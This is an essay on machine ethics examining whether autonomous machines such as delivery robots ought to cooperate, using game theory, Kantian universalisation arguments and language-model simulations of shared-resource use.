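# Whether Machines Ought to Cooperate: The Argument in Machine Ethics

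## The claim that machines ought to cooperate

Machine ethics is the study of how machines that act on their own should behave towards people and other machines, and of how to build them so that they do. One claim within the field is that such machines ought to cooperate with each other, especially where they share roads, pavements and other resources. For example, a delivery robot carrying a meal along a narrow pavement might meet a cleaning robot coming the other way. The robots belong to different firms that have no dealings with each other, and the two machines cannot both pass at full speed. Either robot could hold the middle and force the other to stop, or both could slow down and keep to one side, which would delay each by a few seconds.

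Seng W. Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, states the claim most plainly. In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) holds that machines with different owners that use the same public resources should be cooperative by design, much as engineers already aim for privacy and security by design. Under his "cooperate first" rule, a machine should try to cooperate and consider alternatives only if problems arise. He considers a machine that uses shared public space without cooperating to be antisocial and "not behaving ethically". Robots that make way for each other plausibly deliver more parcels, but it takes a further argument to show that the robot or a person has done something wrong when a robot does not make way.

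Loke's examples involve very different amounts of cooperation. Delivery robots and cleaning robots make way for each other, which delays a robot by a few seconds. Where a walkway narrows, robots from different manufacturers form a single file to leave room for pedestrians, even though this lengthens the robots' journeys. Cars help each other find parking and coordinate their routes, so they all arrive earlier. Machines that travel the streets for their own purposes add their sensor data to a shared map, such as one of a city's cherry blossoms. When a robot breaks down, others come to its aid, though a robot that helps a competitor's machine might fail to make its own delivery.

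The hard part of getting machines to cooperate is that they have different owners. Loke notes that researchers in swarm robotics have long had robots cooperate, but under one controller or owner, who can program the whole fleet. In *Robot-Friendly Cities* (2019), Loke pictured a city crowded with robots on its pavements, cycle lanes and roads, and noted that people do not always welcome them. Two years later he still described urban robots for delivery and shopping as futuristic, but delivery robots are now ordinary. Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, puts the fleet of one American firm, Serve Robotics, at roughly 2,000 machines, up from about 100 a year before, and the fleets of its rivals Starship and Coco in the low thousands. Serve and Coco both run robots on the pavements of Chicago, where each had a robot crash through the glass of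 a bus shelter in the same week, according to Fox Business in *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

### Machine ethics and its kinds of agent

The standard definition of machine ethics allows for a claim about how machines treat each other, though somewhat tentatively. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did much to establish the field. In *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2006), they described it as concerned with how machines behave toward human users and other machines. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they wrote of "human users, and perhaps other machines as well" and contrasted the field with computer ethics, which deals with how people use machines.

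The "perhaps" fits how people in the field have tended to work. Anderson and Anderson introduce the subject in *Machine Ethics* (a 2011 essay collection with the same title as their article) with the examples of a cash machine and a robot that lectures a patient about her medication. Each example involves one machine and the people it serves. Berberich and Diepold deliberately exclude morality between machines from *The Virtuous Machine* (2018). They grant that moral-like behaviour could emerge in a group of interacting machines, but hold that humans must ultimately define machines' moral standards, and they study only how machines deal with people. Others want the field to consider relations between machines too. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes AI experts who demand that autonomous machines learn to find common ground and cooperate with each other as well as with humans.

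How much ethics a machine needs before it can cooperate depends on what sort of agent it is. The philosopher James H. Moor distinguished four kinds, and Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), illustrates them:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar and so reduce the exploitation of children. A delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair user's way also belongs here.
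- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor gives the cash machine that must pay out the right amount. A robot with a fixed routine for stopping when something is in its path would be another.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation, judge what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor called such robots futuristic and took his examples from fiction, among them the robots of Isaac Asimov's stories.
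- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

Moor wants builders to aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thinks full ones are too ambitious for now and implicit ones are not ambitious enough. Loke's "cooperate first" rule requires only an implicit agent, since a designer can build the rule in as a fixed disposition. Another of Loke's principles, under which each machine works out what strategy it would want all of them to play, requires something closer to an explicit agent.

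The line between implicit and explicit is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree, and delivery robots show why. The Russian firm Yandex told Подмосковье сегодня, for the article *«Первая авария будущего»* ("The first accident of the future"), that it trains the neural network that plans its robots' movements on more than 4,000 years of simulated journeys. If one of these robots gives way, its designers may not have written a rule for that situation, but nothing suggests that the robot reasons about ethics.

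### Four questions inside the claim

Loke's thesis conflates four questions: who has the duty, to whom they owe it, how strict it is, and where it holds. Someone could accept the thesis given one set of answers and reject it given another.

The duty to cooperate could belong to designers or to the machines themselves. Loke writes that machines should be "designed and built to be cooperative", which is an instruction to designers, but he also writes that the uncooperative machine does not behave ethically, which places the fault in the machine. In an essay that Anderson and Anderson summarise, Susan Leigh Anderson distinguishes two projects. In one, a designer follows an ethical principle and limits the machine's behaviour accordingly. In the other, the designer gives the machine the principle, or a way to learn it, and the machine uses it to guide its own behaviour.

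Philosophers dispute whether the second project could ever place a duty on a machine. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If that is right, a delivery robot cannot fail in a duty. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related doubt about the whole field: weak notions of a machine "having an ethics" fall short of what people would normally count as enough, and strong notions may describe machines that do not exist yet. For present-day robots, it seems safest to put the duty on the people who design and deploy them. Loke's practical demand to build robots that make way stays the same whoever is responsible. Who is responsible matters more after something has gone wrong, such as when a robot has blocked a pavement because of something it learned in a simulator.

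The question of whom the duty protects is easier to overlook. The delivery robot might owe it to the cleaning robot to make way, to the firm that owns the cleaning robot, or to the people who walk on the pavement and want it clean. A duty to the robot itself assumes that robots have moral standing. Susan Leigh Anderson points out that a machine which acts on moral principles has to know whether it should itself "count" when it works out what to do, and she expects this to be particularly difficult for intelligent, autonomous machines. The philosopher Steve Torrance holds that only organic beings are genuinely sentient and that only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern. Loke does not need to settle whether robots have moral standing, because the benefits he lists, such as earlier arrivals and more room for pedestrians, go to people and firms. But he does need to choose between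 owners and passers-by, because two robots could cooperate in a way that suits both their owners and leaves a pedestrian standing in the road.

Loke's wording varies on how strict the requirement to cooperate is. Within one abstract he calls cooperation both an "imperative" and a "favourable requirement", and he compares it with cooperation among humans, which people often view favourably. The comparison supports less than he wants, because people admire someone who stops to push a stranger's car out of the snow but do not usually accuse those who walk past of breaking a rule. Loke needs the strict version for at least part of his programme, since he would let a robot operate in open urban spaces only if it were certified as "pro-social and cooperative", and a city could hardly justify banning a robot if cooperation were merely admirable. The most defensible reading is probably that making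 way is required, because it takes little effort and prevents a nuisance, while helping with the map of cherry blossoms is good but optional.

It is also unclear where the duty holds. Loke's general thesis is that machines should cooperate "especially if they share public spaces", which suggests that the duty also exists elsewhere but is stronger in public spaces. Yet when he calls a machine unethical, he refers only to machines that use shared public space. The two versions rest on different reasons. If machines should cooperate because space is scarce and several owners want it, a robot alone in its owner's warehouse has no such duty. If they should cooperate because it is a rule that one could will everyone to follow, it is hard to see why that robot would be exempt.

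### Cooperation, coordination and coexistence

Loke's main definition of cooperation, taken from a dictionary, is doing something together or working together toward a shared aim. By that standard, the two robots on the narrow pavement do not cooperate when they make way for each other, because one is trying to reach a door and the other is sweeping the pavement. They need *coordination*, which means adjusting one's actions so that they do not clash with those of others, with or without a shared aim. *Coexistence* is less demanding still, and means using the same space at the same time without necessarily sharing an aim. Two robots at opposite ends of a square coexist. If they time their crossings to avoid meeting in the middle, they coordinate, and if they set out to map the square together, they cooperate.

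If keeping the pavement clear counts as an aim the robots share, then any two parties that would rather not collide also share an aim, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. Loke half concedes the point when he ends his list of urban cases by saying that they motivate cooperation "or at least, coordinated actions" among machines.

The distinction matters in practice because a disposition to cooperate does not by itself produce coordination. In Balashikha, near Moscow, two delivery robots met on a narrow pavement and stopped bumper to bumper. According to Подмосковье сегодня, their programs should have made them back up in turn or change course, but there was no room to manoeuvre and both robots tried to give way at the same moment. The newspaper names no source for this diagnosis, and its headline describes the robots as refusing to yield, so the explanation is tentative. If it is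 correct, each robot did what a considerate designer would have wanted, yet together they blocked the pavement. NEWS.ru, in *Опубликовано видео упершихся друг в друга роботов-курьеров*, describes a similar meeting in Moscow, where two robots failed to get past each other for two minutes, until one reversed and pulled in tight against a wall and the other passed on the kerb side. One robot had to wait while the other went, so telling both to give way would not have solved the problem, and neither would telling both to go ahead.

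A common owner does not guarantee coordination either, although it ought to make it easier. Futurism, in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, describes two robots, apparently both Serve's, that came face to face in Hollywood beside a group of emergency workers. One of them backed out after half a minute. CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) that a swarm of Coco's robots in Chicago drew complaints from residents about traffic jams on the pavements. So some of the trouble Loke hopes to cure with an ethic of cooperation between owners already occurs within a single fleet, where there is no conflict of interest and the remedy is better engineering.

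### Two games

Game theorists use "cooperation" in a narrower sense, to mean choosing the action that is best for all players if they all choose it. Two games recur in the arguments about cooperative machines, and each has a different obstacle to cooperation.

In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the obstacle to cooperation is the temptation to defect. Suppose two delivery firms each decide whether their robots will keep to one side of the pavement (cooperate) or run down the middle at full speed (defect). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the firm choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the firm choosing the column.

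| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other firm cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other firm defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Each firm therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the other firm will cooperate with probability *x*, cooperating brings 3*x* on average and defecting brings 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Defecting therefore brings 1 + *x* more on average, so its advantage grows as a firm becomes more confident that the other will cooperate.

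In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The obstacle to cooperation is each hunter's doubt that the other will join in. The pavement equivalent would be a common radio protocol for passing in narrow places, which works only if both firms install it.

| | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Rabbit | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

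Here neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, since a rabbit is worth 3 and a share of the stag is worth 4. Hunting rabbits is also stable, though worse for both, because a hunter who switches to the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the probability *x* that the other hunter will do so is above three quarters, because 4*x* has to exceed 3, so a hunter who is only fairly confident should take the rabbit.

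Calling cooperation a moral duty makes more difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gives anything up by cooperating if the others can be relied on, so a credible common standard might work as well as an ethic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner has to forgo an available gain to cooperate. Loke works with the Stag Hunt and expects many situations on the street to resemble it. That expectation is untested here, and there is some reason to doubt it, because shared roads and crowded pavements look a good deal like a commons. The philosopher Peter Danielson, in his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as the model of the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more.

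Which game the machines are in depends on the players' values as well as on the street, because those values partly determine the payoffs. Danielson cites work by Peter Kollock, who used human subjects to test a model in which moral agents cooperate because they perceive a social dilemma as an assurance game (another name for the Stag Hunt). A designer who sets a robot's objectives has more control over its values than any parent or teacher has over a child's. But an owner who pays for the robot may still see a Prisoner's Dilemma.

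The argument began with games of this sort, well before robots reached the pavements. For the tournaments behind his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod had experts submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, which let researchers study cooperation between programs by experiment. Danielson's own 1992 book, *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games*, aimed for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which he later said game theory considers impossible. From 2008, Mark Waser argued more broadly that the purpose of morality is to make cooperation possible, and that designers should build machines accordingly. Loke's commentary appeared as a preprint in 2021. *Designed to cooperate*, published in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*, moved the discussion from virtual games to the street and tried to ground the duty to cooperate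 in Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will that everyone follow the same rule.

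## The Kantian argument for cooperating first

Kant published his test, the Formula of Universal Law, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785. It applies to a *maxim*, the rule a person acts on, which includes both the action and its purpose. Before acting, the person imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose does the same thing, a step philosophers call *universalisation*. They go ahead only if they can will, without contradiction, both that world and their own action in it. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he does not intend to. His plan works only because most people do not do the same. If everyone who needed money made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not borrow by making one.

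A robot that holds the middle of a narrow pavement to pass oncoming robots without slowing down likewise depends on them to give way. If every robot held the middle, none could pass without slowing.

### Computing the universal law test

The test appeals to people who want to program ethics because it looks like a procedure, and nobody has to write a list of forbidden acts first. Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, was one of the first to ask what such a program would need. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, an essay he first published in 2006, considers three views of how the test works, which delivery robots can illustrate:

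- *Mere consistency.* The machine takes a maxim and a stock of facts and deduces whether the universalised maxim contradicts itself. Two robots cannot occupy the same strip of pavement, so the program would reject "hold the middle in order to pass without slowing".
- *Commonsense practical reasoning.* The machine also uses generalisations that have exceptions. It might conclude that a robot standing still on the pavement is in the way, then withdraw the conclusion when it detects that the robot has stopped for a child. Logicians call such inference non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.
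- *Coherence.* The machine already holds many beliefs and maxims, and checks whether a new maxim fits among them. If it does not fit, something has to go, much as a person who learns a surprising fact has to give up an earlier belief.

Powers described these options but did not build any of them. Bentzen and Lindner (2017) say in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that he gave no detailed formalisation, and they considered the problem still open.

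Mere consistency is probably the easiest of the three to program, but it may achieve very little. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, worried that a simple consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, traces this objection to Hegel and applies it to a more recent proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson. They propose that an act is permissible if one could rationally believe it would still be possible in a world where everyone had the same plan. This rules out stealing a watch from a shop, because shops would tighten their security until theft became nearly impossible. It does not rule out ignoring people in need, because a society of egoists, though awful, could exist, as Kant granted. He objected that nobody could rationally *will* to live in such a society,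 but Kim, Hooker and Donaldson leave out that half of Kant's test.

Kant also seems to have relied on extra premises. His argument against suicide motivated by self-love depends on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. McDonald reports that Powers doubted a machine could easily use such premises, because they hold in general but allow exceptions.

### A formalisation from 2026

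*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) is the most developed attempt to fill these gaps. It presents a logic in which a maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". The logic first generalises the maxim, so that a named person becomes "some agent" and everyone with the purpose performs the action. It then assumes that the agent wills this world and wills to act on the maxim within it. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

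Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction when a maxim is universalized. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action becomes inconceivable once everyone performs it. This rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would disappear, but not murder, which needs no social practice and so remains conceivable. The teleological reading appeals to purposes that rational agents supposedly have by nature. Olson prefers the practical reading, associated with Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone performed it. For example, someone who murders a rival candidate to hold a job securely would not be secure in a world where every candidate did the same.

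Olson's proofs still depend on facts that a person has to supply. For the false promise, one such fact is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. Taken literally, this means a single false promise would end all lending. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the logic will need terms such as "few" and "most". The verdict for robots would then depend on how many of them share the purpose. If every robot held the middle of the pavement to save time, the plan would defeat itself on a crowded pavement but still work on an empty one.

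The verdict is also difficult to compute. To show that a maxim is permissible, a program has to prove that no contradiction follows from it, and no general procedure can always do this in a logic as expressive as Olson's. By default, Olson treats a maxim as impermissible unless the logic can prove it permissible, so a robot that ran the full test might classify harmless actions as forbidden.

The part of the Kantian argument most relevant to cooperation concerns helping. Suppose someone adopts the maxim of never helping others, so as to have more leisure. If everyone did this, nobody would get help. But everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, as infants and patients do, and only a living person can will anything. So whoever wills the maxim wills both to be alive and not to be alive. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will. It produces an *imperfect duty*, which requires people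 to help sometimes and to some extent. A maxim that defeats its own purpose, like the false promise, involves a contradiction in conception and produces a *perfect duty*, which allows no such latitude.

### Loke's two principles

Loke takes two principles from Kant. The first is that "cooperate first" is a good candidate for a maxim that everyone could follow. The second is that each machine should ask before it acts, "what strategy would I want all of us to play?" He calls this the K-question, and it replaces the usual question in game theory, which is what strategy is best for me given what the others do.

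The argument for "cooperate first" has a gap, because the fact that everyone could follow a maxim shows only that following it is permissible. Many maxims pass this test, such as "hunt rabbits in order to eat". To show that machines *must* cooperate, Loke would have to show that refusing to cooperate fails the test. Olson's logic makes this explicit by defining an act as obligatory for a purpose when not doing it for that purpose is impermissible.

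This test gives different results for Loke's examples of refusal. Refusing to make way in order to arrive sooner fails on a busy pavement, because nobody arrives sooner if everybody refuses. Withholding sensor data to save power passes, because the maxim still achieves its purpose if every robot adopts it: there would be no shared map, but each robot would save power. Ignoring broken-down robots in order to deliver on time also passes, at least if breakdowns are rare. One could look for a contradiction in the will instead, but Olson's argument relies on the fact that human beings die without help, whereas a stranded robot can wait for its owner's van. The universal law test therefore supports a firm duty to make way but gives much weaker support to the other kinds of cooperation on Loke's list.

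Loke compares his two principles using the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 3, both principles recommend hunting the stag. If the rabbit is worth 5 instead, two hunters who follow "cooperate first" still hunt the stag and get 4 each. Two hunters who ask the K-question would each want everyone to hunt rabbits, so they separate and get 5 each. Loke still says they *intend* to cooperate, since each considered what would be best for both.

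So "cooperate first" is best understood as a rule of thumb, and whether it is a good one depends on the mix of encounters machines face. Suppose the rabbit is worth 3 in a share *s* of encounters and 5 in the rest. Machines that always hunt the stag together average 4, and machines that always hunt rabbits average 5 − 2*s*, so always cooperating is better if more than half of encounters favour it. Machines that correctly answer the K-question each time average 5 − *s*, which is at least as good as either. But they need to know the payoffs to do this, and Loke allows that a machine might not be able to answer the question adequately when people are also involved.

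### Roemer's version and a shared pavement

The K-question comes from the economist John Roemer, whose book *How We Cooperate* (2019) develops a theory of what he calls Kantian optimisation. In its simplest form, the theory covers symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Each player chooses the *x* that maximises *u*(*x*, *x*, ..., *x*), each player's payoff when everyone chooses *x*. Like players in ordinary game theory, Roemer's players care about their own payoffs and need not be altruists, but they compare only outcomes in which everyone acts alike.

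Suppose two firms run delivery robots on the same pavement. Firm *i* chooses how many robots to run, xᵢ. Every additional robot slows the others down, so each robot earns 12 − x₁ − x₂, and firm *i* earns xᵢ(12 − x₁ − x₂) in total.

A self-interested firm takes the other firm's number of robots as given. Firm 1 does best where 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, and firm 2's condition is symmetric, so each runs 4 robots and earns 4 × 4 = 16. A firm that asks the K-question supposes that both firms will run the same number *x*, and maximises *x*(12 − 2*x*). If both firms do this, each runs 3 robots and earns 3 × 6 = 18, which is 2 more than the self-interested firms earn.

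| What the firms do | Robots | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow self-interest | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Both ask the K-question | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 |
| Only firm 1 asks it, and firm 2 adapts | 3 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

The last row shows the risk. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 will run 3 robots, its best reply is to run (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. (The half robot could be one that runs every other day.) Firm 2 then earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and firm 1 earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. Together they earn 33.75, which is more than the 32 they earn when both are selfish, but firm 1 earns 2.5 less than it would in that case and firm 2 earns 4.25 more.

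If the firms can choose only between 3 and 4 robots, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm does better running 4 whatever the other does, since it earns 20 instead of 18 if the other runs 3, and 16 instead of 15 if the other runs 4. But each firm earns more when both run 3 than when both run 4, so the answer to the K-question is to cooperate, as it is in the Stag Hunt. Firm 1 still can't be sure that firm 2 will ask the same question, and what a machine should do about that is a separate problem.

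### Unequal players

The example works neatly because the firms are identical. Loke notes that he has assumed symmetry and that machines with different payoffs may answer the K-question differently, but the consequences are worse than he suggests.

Suppose that firm 2 has older robots, each of which costs 4 more to run, so that it earns x₂(8 − x₁ − x₂). Firm 1 would still want both firms to run 3 robots, but firm 2 would want both to run 2. If each acts on its own answer, firm 1 earns 3 × 7 = 21 and firm 2 earns 2 × 3 = 6. Self-interested firms would run about 5.3 and 1.3 robots and earn about 28.4 and 1.8. Acting on the K-question therefore leaves the efficient firm worse off and lowers the total from about 30.2 to 27. It does help the weaker firm, which might be a reason to favour it, but Loke's claim that cooperation benefits everyone no longer holds.

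Roemer has a version for unequal players. Each player asks whether they would want everyone to scale their activity up or down by the same factor, and the players are in equilibrium when nobody would. In the original example with identical firms, any split that adds up to 6 robots meets this condition, including 3 and 3 but also 5 and 1, which earn 30 and 6. The condition determines how heavily the firms use the pavement in total, but not each firm's share. With the older robots, firm 1 wants a total of 6 and firm 2 wants a total of 4, so no arrangement in which both firms use the pavement satisfies both.

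The same difficulty came up in a discussion of *Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, a forum post that reads Kant as choosing a policy for all rational agents at once. One commenter observed that agents who rank outcomes identically should be able to coordinate this way, but that their case is much less general than that of agents with different preferences. Firms that compete for customers have different preferences almost by definition.

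### How broadly to describe the rule

Even with identical players, the answer depends on how one describes the options. If the two robots stuck in Balashikha could only give way or go ahead, the best rule that both could follow would be to choose at random. If each gives way with probability *p*, they get past each other on each attempt with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half, and at that value they need two attempts on average. But if the options include "the robot heading north goes first", both can follow that rule and pass on the first attempt. Asking the K-question leads to this rule only if it is among the options considered.

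Kantians have long faced the same problem with maxims, since nearly anything passes if the maxim is narrow enough. A firm could propose that robots with its own logo go first, and since only its robots carry the logo, universalising the rule changes nothing. Olson's logic blocks this by replacing names with variables. It also leaves the circumstances of an action out of the maxim, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. But Olson admits that the logic may still permit a murder if someone describes it, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells.

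Leaving the circumstances out of a maxim also causes problems. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong unless the pain is a legal punishment. But if the person was unjustly convicted, the punishment is wrong too. The universal law test can be applied to a maxim at any of these levels of detail, but it does not determine which level to use. The same question arises when a robot carrying a defibrillator refuses to give way, since its maxim could include or omit the defibrillator.

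Sanwoolu answers that people choose the level by practical judgement, and that the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, can do the equivalent for a machine. The evidence is a conversation with Google's Gemini about a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first proposed a maxim about wasting energy, which failed. When asked for alternatives, it offered one about using whatever appliances are available, which probably failed, and one about not being able to afford a better oven, which it called "trickier". The conversation shows that a language model can produce plausible maxims, but not that it can solve Dancy's problem of telling which one to test.

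### Whether this is Kant's ethics

The K-question is what a machine, or its owner, would *want* everyone to do. Olson describes this as a common misreading of Kant, who asks whether one can will a maxim for everyone without contradiction. Asking what one would like others to do is closer to the Golden Rule.

Kant's test and the K-question can give different answers. In the original Stag Hunt, hunting rabbits passes Kant's test, because a hunter can still catch a rabbit when everyone hunts rabbits. It fails the K-question, because everyone would be better off hunting the stag. On the pavement, two firms that each run 4 robots to make a living can both succeed, so their maxim also passes Kant's test, although the answer to the K-question is to run 3 each.

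Slate Star Codex's *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014) warns against a related mistake. Many people think Kant condemns lying because a world in which everyone lied would be horrible. That reasoning is rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general adoption would have the best results. Gemini made this mistake about Harry's oven when it reasoned that universal use of inefficient appliances would exhaust resources. Roemer's formula comes close to rule utilitarianism. In a symmetric game where everyone chooses *x*, each player gets an equal share of the total, so the *x* that is best for one player also produces the largest total. A utilitarian choosing one rule for identical firms would also choose 3 robots.

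Kant's own formula may not be the right standard either. In *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, Forschler argues that Kant's premises support only the weaker requirement that if certain conditions justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone in those conditions. Forschler holds that the Formula of Universal Law replaces this with a quite different kind of universalisation. The weaker requirement would not settle how many robots to run, since a firm could consistently hold that both firms are entitled to run 4.

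This limits what Loke can borrow from Kant but does not refute him, since he calls his ethic only "Kant-inspired". The objection to making an exception of oneself is the part of Kant's test that carries over best. Firm 2 earns 20.25 only because firm 1 holds back. If both ran 4.5 robots, each would earn 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. The Kantian case against exploiting a firm that cooperates is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring a firm to cut back from 4 robots to 3 while its competitor still runs 4.

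### Tonkens's objection and White's reply

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that even if engineers could build a Kantian machine, Kant's ethics would forbid it. White sets out this objection in *Autonomous Reboot* in order to answer it. A moral agent in Kant's sense is rational and free, so it can sometimes choose to do wrong. According to Tonkens, machine ethicists want a machine that always acts ethically because its program determines what it does, and such a machine would not be a Kantian agent. If engineers did build a free machine, they would have created a being that deserves respect for its own sake in order to use it as a tool. The second formulation of Kant's categorical imperative forbids treating such beings merely as means. Tonkens adds that a free machine would be entitled to rights and a status similar to those of human beings, which he assumes machine ethicists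 do not want to grant.

White accepts much of this, including the point that a true Kantian machine must be able to act immorally, but he draws a different conclusion. He argues that suitably built machines would belong to the moral community and that people would have to give them rights. He even claims that morality requires engineers to create fully autonomous agents. He sees the conflict that Tonkens found as a reason against the goal of a perfectly obedient machine. This position is coherent, but it offers little to a delivery firm, because a robot that was free in White's sense could decide not to deliver parcels.

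Loke's proposal largely avoids the dispute because his robots do not need to be Kantian agents. Sanwoolu distinguishes holding a machine morally accountable from holding it to moral constraints. A child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it does the right thing, even if she does not yet understand why. A robot could follow a universalisable rule in the same way. If so, Kant's test applies to the people who choose the rule. A designer would have to ask whether every designer could build robots that push through to deliver faster.

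### A duty of right or a duty of virtue

Kant distinguished *duties of right*, which other people may force someone to fulfil, from *duties of virtue*, which depend on self-restraint. A court can make a borrower repay a loan, but nobody can make the borrower do it out of respect for duty. Duties of virtue, such as helping others, also leave people some choice about when to act and how much to do.

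The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright argues in the 2022 essay *Rightful Machines* that machine ethics should begin with duties of right, because everyone could accept these duties, whereas people dispute what virtue requires in particular cases. Wright's *A Kantian Course Correction for Machine Ethics* adds that disagreements between ethical theories are even harder to resolve, which leaves designers without guidance. The standard for right comes from Kant. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) quotes him as saying that a rightful action "can coexist with the freedom of every other under a universal law".

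Wright applies this standard to the trolley problem, in which a machine must choose which of two groups of people to harm, but the standard also sorts Loke's examples rather well. A firm whose robots block the pavement takes away other people's freedom to use it, so a city may compel the firm to make its robots give way. A firm whose robots pass a competitor's broken-down robot without helping has not interfered with anyone's freedom. It may have failed to be generous, which is a matter of virtue if it is a moral matter at all. Testing refusals with Olson's logic produced the same division.

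Treating cooperation as a duty of right also changes what the rule should look like. Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that enforceable laws must be consistent and precise, and that programmers should expose conflicts between legal duties so that lawmakers can resolve them. When two robots meet on a pavement where only one can pass, their owners have equal claims to it. Loke's rule, "cooperate first", does not settle which robot goes, so by Wright's standard it is too vague to enforce. A rule that the robot heading downhill reverses to the nearest wide point would settle the matter.

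Loke's certification scheme seems to enforce virtue as well as right. He could reply that a city may attach conditions to the commercial use of its pavements, much as a market charges its traders for cleaning. A firm that objects to sharing its hazard data could stay off the pavement. This reply is plausible for conditions that concern how people share the space, but it would be harder to defend requiring robots to photograph the cherry blossoms.

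### Universalisation in an experiment

These arguments do not show whether machines that universalise would share a resource better. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, each controlled by a language model, shared a fishery, a pasture or a river for up to twelve simulated months. In the fishery, the lake held at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches and then discussed the results, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit. If the stock fell below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapsed. When the lake was full, the agents could take 10 tonnes each and it would be full again a month later, so 10 tonnes was the most that any agent could want everyone to take every month.

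Most of the 15 models tested exhausted the resource. Even the best one made it last the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence of universalising reasoning to the agents' prompt: if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink. With this addition, the resource lasted about four months longer on average.

The result is encouraging for Loke, but the prompt also included the largest sustainable catch, which the simulation had already calculated. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the agents were helped by that figure or by the reason to universalise. The researchers attributed the failures largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they took, which suggests that the figure mattered a good deal.

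A 2025 replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Large models sustained the resource with or without the universalising prompt, and smaller models failed without it. If the prompt worked by making agents more moral, it should have helped the large models too, unless they were already doing as well as they could. When the replication mixed strong and weak models in one group, the strong ones could lead the weak ones to behave more sustainably. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The design also makes the K-question easier, because the five agents have equal access to the lake and the same use for the fish. The two delivery firms with old and new robots are not so evenly matched.

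## The argument that morality exists to make cooperation possible

Kant's test examines the rule behind an action. Another argument for cooperative machines starts from what morality is for:

1. Morality is whatever solves the problems of cooperation that arise when individuals live together.
2. Some machines solve such problems, as two delivery robots do when they get past each other on a narrow pavement.
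3. Therefore those machines behave morally.

Each step needs support. The claim that morality consists only of solutions to problems of cooperation is partly a factual claim about human societies. The claim that the robots solve such a problem depends on what counts as cooperating. If keeping out of each other's way is enough, then two lifts that share out the calls in a building also cooperate. The conclusion follows only if "morally" means the same thing for robots as for people. Even then, the argument would not show that anyone has a duty to build such machines.

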